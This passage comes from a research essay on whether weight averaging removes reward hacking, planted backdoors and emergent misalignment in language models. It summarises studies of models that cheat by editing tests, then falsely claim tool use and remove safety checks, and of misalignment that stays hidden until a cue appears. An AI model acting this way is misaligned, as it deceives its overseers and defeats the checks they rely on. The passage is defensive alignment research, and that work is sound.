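The clearest evidence for removal comes from small models. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a shortcut in part of the training data, a rule for predicting the label from two made-up tokens. In one version, the label depended on which token came first. They trained six models, each with a different shortcut, until each followed its rule at least 95% of the time.

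Averaging all six models reduced accuracy on the shortcut tests to about chance. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly, so the averaged model was at least as useful as the original models. The tests used the exact inputs that had triggered each shortcut, so the result comes close to removal in the strict sense.

A single model trained on the pooled data still learned most of the shortcuts, because each rule still predicted the label in that data. But joint training did well in another experiment, where the flaw was a link between a tweet's label and its author's gender or age. Pooling the datasets weakened that link. The gap between predictions for men and women was 0.122 in the gender-biased model, 0.047 after averaging and 0.033 after joint training. For rewards, these results suggest that joint training can remove an exploit when another reward in the sum penalizes it, but probably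 won't otherwise.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, ran a similar test on backdoors, behaviours that an attacker plants behind a trigger such as a rare word. They planted a different backdoor in each of five BERT models, then averaged the five with one clean model. On film reviews, the attacks succeeded 95.0% of the time on the backdoored models and 23.1% on the averaged model. The clean model gave the attacker's answer 18.4% of the time through ordinary mistakes, so the averaged model kept little of the planted behaviour. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed at 92.9%.

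Averaging more models weakened the rare-word attack, which still worked 59.3% of the time after averaging one backdoored model with one clean one, but 12.7% of the time with all six models. On a question-answering dataset, the six-model average stayed further from the clean model's result, at 26.5% against 15.4%.

*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports the same pattern as the older *Fuse to Forget* and backdoor experiments. Averaging mostly preserves what the models share and quickly degrades what only one of them has learned, as the $p^2$ result for reward models would also predict.

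### Useful behaviour fades as well

Averaging does not distinguish rare exploits from rare skills. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) examined training examples that specialist models got right and their merge got wrong. More than half of these examples were among the hardest 30%. Leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merged models worse.

Averaging can also weaken safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged each of two instruction-following models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its pretrained version. As the pretrained version's share grew, scores on a test of avoiding toxic text fell to around the pretrained models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed.

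An averaged model that exploits its reward less may therefore also refuse less or solve fewer hard problems. A fair test of whether averaging removes reward hacking needs to measure both refusals and performance on hard problems.

### What happens when the models share a fault

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tested merging on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on harmful advice in one narrow area can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The study used public adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, some trained on bad medical advice and others on risky financial advice. Both kinds of adapter produced the same broad misbehaviour.

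They then averaged the medical adapter with either the financial adapter or a harmless adapter scaled to the same size. The table shows the percentage of the broad misbehaviour that remained. For averages with the financial adapter, 100% is the rate halfway between the two models' rates, or their weighted average if the shares were unequal. For averages with the harmless adapter, 100% is the medical model's own rate.

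| Partner's share of the average | Qwen, financial partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, financial partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 25% | 84 | 51 | 86 | 30 |
| 40% | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 50% | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |

Averaging with a harmless model halved the weight changes and left only 1% of the behaviour, but nearly all of it remained when the other model had the same fault. A developer can't assume that two runs have separate faults just because their training data or most visible mistakes differ.

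Joint training can also produce behaviour that averaging can't. In Zhou and Rodolà's other experiments, models read another model's internal activations and answered questions about them. One specialist had trained on classification and another on answering questions about hidden instructions. The models were tested on a task none had trained for, which was to find a secret word that the model being read had learned to conceal. A jointly trained model found it 23.7% of the time, compared with at most 9.5% for either specialist and between 6.2% and 12.6% for the merges. No weighted sum of the two specialists' weight changes could reproduce most of the joint model's change. Joint training might likewise produce an exploit that takes two skills to discover, or a useful ability, that a merge would not.

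### When the warning sign fades first

Averaging with the harmless partner usually weakened broad misbehaviour more than the narrow behaviour the model was trained on. When the partner made up 40% of the average, the Qwen medical model kept 10% of its broad misbehaviour but 37% of its bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà tested four adapters at seven mixing shares and found that the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 cases and significantly worse in none.

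This could mislead a safety check. Suppose only one of the models being merged gives harmful answers, to 40% of medical questions and 20% of general ones. The merged model would give harmful answers to about 15% and 2% of those questions, respectively. A developer who tests only general questions might conclude that the problem is nearly gone, even though the model still gives dangerous medical advice.

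The reason seems to be redundancy. When Zhou and Rodolà deleted a random 40% of an adapter's weight changes, the narrow behaviour kept roughly 30% of its strength in Qwen and 20% in Llama. The broad behaviour never exceeded about 10%.

A strong enough partner can remove both the broad and the narrow misbehaviour. An adapter trained for retrieval, at its natural size, did so with a 10% share. The merging method also matters. With a 10% share for the same-sized harmless partner, plain averaging left 85% of both behaviours in Qwen, while TIES left 48% of the broad one and 66% of the narrow one. These results are all for low-rank adapters, so averaging full networks could turn out differently.

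Some developers merge models to make them safer. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) combined medical and financial Llama 3 models with a safety-trained one, and reports large safety gains with little or no loss of expertise. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averaged fine-tuned models with their own earlier versions, which recovered some of the safety lost during fine-tuning. Both results are expected when the other model in the merge lacks the fault. But Zhou and Rodolà's medical example is a reason to test such a merge in the specialist model's field as well as on general safety questions.

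### From reward hacks to wider misbehaviour

Models that learn to exploit a reward can also pick up behaviour that the reward never covered. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studied two OpenAI models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. One, from the o3-mini family, was trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that didn't detect when the model changed the tests. By the end of training, the model was trying to cheat about 80% of the time. The other was GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 6,000 written examples of cheating.

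The GPT-4o and o3-mini models both scored 0% on the main test for malicious answers. But compared with similar models that hadn't learned to cheat, both were more likely to falsely claim to have used a tool they couldn't access, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of another goal, such as efficiency. The GPT-4o model also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, but the o3-mini model didn't.

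There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether merging dilutes this kind of spread. The closest evidence is from Zhou and Rodolà's adapters, which learned bad advice rather than reward hacks. If reward hacks behave the same way, averaging one cheating model with honest ones would weaken the deception faster than the cheating, but averaging several models that each cheat differently could weaken their separate ways of cheating while keeping the deception they share.

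### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

The best evidence for hiding comes from mixing training data, a form of joint training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions.

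They then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template that looked like Python code. With only 20% insecure code in training, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2%.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They tested it with pairs of questions that differed only in whether they mentioned the sea. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

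Later training on good examples can also leave behind a cue that triggers misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000, and their GPT-4o model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the code template, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

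These results may not carry over to averaging. In joint training, the model is optimized on good and bad examples together, so it can learn to behave badly only when a prompt resembles the bad ones. Averaging has no step that could teach a model this distinction, but a policy may learn it during its own training, before averaging. Reward hacking is especially likely to depend on a cue, because an exploit such as editing tests only earns reward where there are tests to edit. If all the runs learned the exploit in the same setting, their average could easily keep it there and show no sign of it elsewhere.

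### Repairing the reward model directly

If the developer knows what the exploit is, there is a more direct option. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit a reward model so that it stops rewarding particular kinds of bad answer. Write the last layer's score as $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the internal representation of the response and $w$ holds the layer's weights. HARVE changes only $w$:

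1. Collect pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one of about the same length, in which the hacked answer has one specific fault.
2. Find the pairs where the reward model prefers the hacked answer.
3. For each kind of fault, average the difference in $h$ between the hacked and the good answers. This gives one direction per fault.
4. Subtract from $w$ the part that lies along these directions, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$.

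Suppose $h$ has two numbers, correctness and confident tone, and $w = (1, 2)$. A correct but cautious answer with $h = (2, 0)$ scores 2, while a wrong but confident one with $h = (0, 2)$ scores 4. If the direction for this fault lies entirely along tone, then setting $\alpha = 1$ changes $w$ to $(1, 0)$, and the correct answer scores 2 while the wrong one scores 0.

The benchmark used to test the method has 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 kinds of fault. Lawyers wrote or revised the good answers on law and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote them to add a fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark. Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but each did very poorly on some kinds of fault. One model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer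 higher only 21% of the time when the fault was missing caveats.

They edited each model to reduce its three or four worst faults. On those faults, the models preferred the good answer 62% of the time on average before editing and 86% after. Fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with general preference data reached about 70%. (The paper's text gives the average gain as 21.1 points, but its table gives about 24.) On the other faults, five models improved and three got worse, by at most 1.9 points.

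Removing the full directions gained 16.7 points. In the same test, removing only what was specific to each fault gained 5.3 points. Removing a general "polished style" direction had almost no effect on the targeted faults.

Averaging works without anyone knowing what the exploit is, as long as most of the models lack it. HARVE needs examples of the exploit, but it can fix a fault that every available reward model shares. The eight models also had quite different weaknesses. On one kind of surface imitation, one model scored the good answer higher 34% of the time, and another did so 94% of the time. A prediction ensemble could make use of such differences, but weight averaging can't combine models of different sizes and designs.

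HARVE can fail by overcorrecting. The best strength for the eight models ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, and any strength above 1 makes the edited model penalize what it used to reward. In the toy example, $\alpha = 1.25$ gives $w = (1, -0.5)$, and a correct and confident answer now scores 1, less than a correct and cautious one. A policy might exploit this by hedging everything. Liu and colleagues never trained a policy against an edited reward model, so nobody knows whether the gains would persist under optimization.

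The nearest equivalent for policies is to subtract a task vector for the unwanted behaviour, as in the earlier example with toxic comments. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting too much often makes the model less fluent and worse at its tasks.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of this evidence comes from averaging policies that had learned to exploit a reward and then looking for the exploit everywhere it might survive. Existing methods would be enough for such an experiment:

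1. Choose a task where a program can check the true answer, and a proxy reward with two known flaws. Train eight policies on it. Show all eight a few examples of the first exploit before training, and show only one of them the second.
2. Average the eight policies and match the average with single policies at the same KL divergence, as in the earlier test for overoptimization.
3. Compare how useful the policies are on prompts where neither exploit is possible.
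4. Count exploits with the exact checker. For behaviour that it can't check, use people or a model with different pretraining from the reward model.
5. Report the results separately for each type of prompt, using matched pairs like the questions about road trips and fishing trips. Include tests for deception and for removing safety checks.
6. Continue training from the average, from a matched single policy and from the original starting model, and record how soon each exploit returns.

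To measure cheating by prompt type, the developer needs to plan how many prompts of each type to test. If a policy gives 300 responses to one type of prompt without cheating, the developer can be 95% confident that its true cheating rate on that type is below 1%. If that type makes up 2% of all prompts, a random sample would need about 15,000 prompts to include 300 of them, so writing them deliberately is much more efficient.

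To test whether averaging only delayed an exploit, a developer can train the averaged model further and measure how quickly the exploit returns. Speed matters because the exploit might come back whatever the developer did. If the averaged model takes as long to relearn the exploit as the original starting model took to learn it, averaging has probably erased most of what training had taught. If it relearns much faster, the exploit was still close by in weight space. Flatness can't show whether the exploit was erased, since a policy that exploits its reward can also be in a flat region.

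Even a small remnant of an exploit after averaging could make a large difference. The policy that never learned to exploit its judge's flaw had found the exploit only about once in 15,000 attempts. At that rate, the exploit would appear about once every 15 steps in a run that samples 1,000 responses per step. If averaging leaves it in 1% of responses, it would appear about ten times per step.

The planted exploits would show what averaging does to shared and unshared faults, but not how common each kind is in practice. To measure that, the experimenters would have to train another set of policies without hints and count how many find each exploit. If most runs find the same few exploits, averaging the policies would do little to dilute them, and improving the reward would be a better use of effort.
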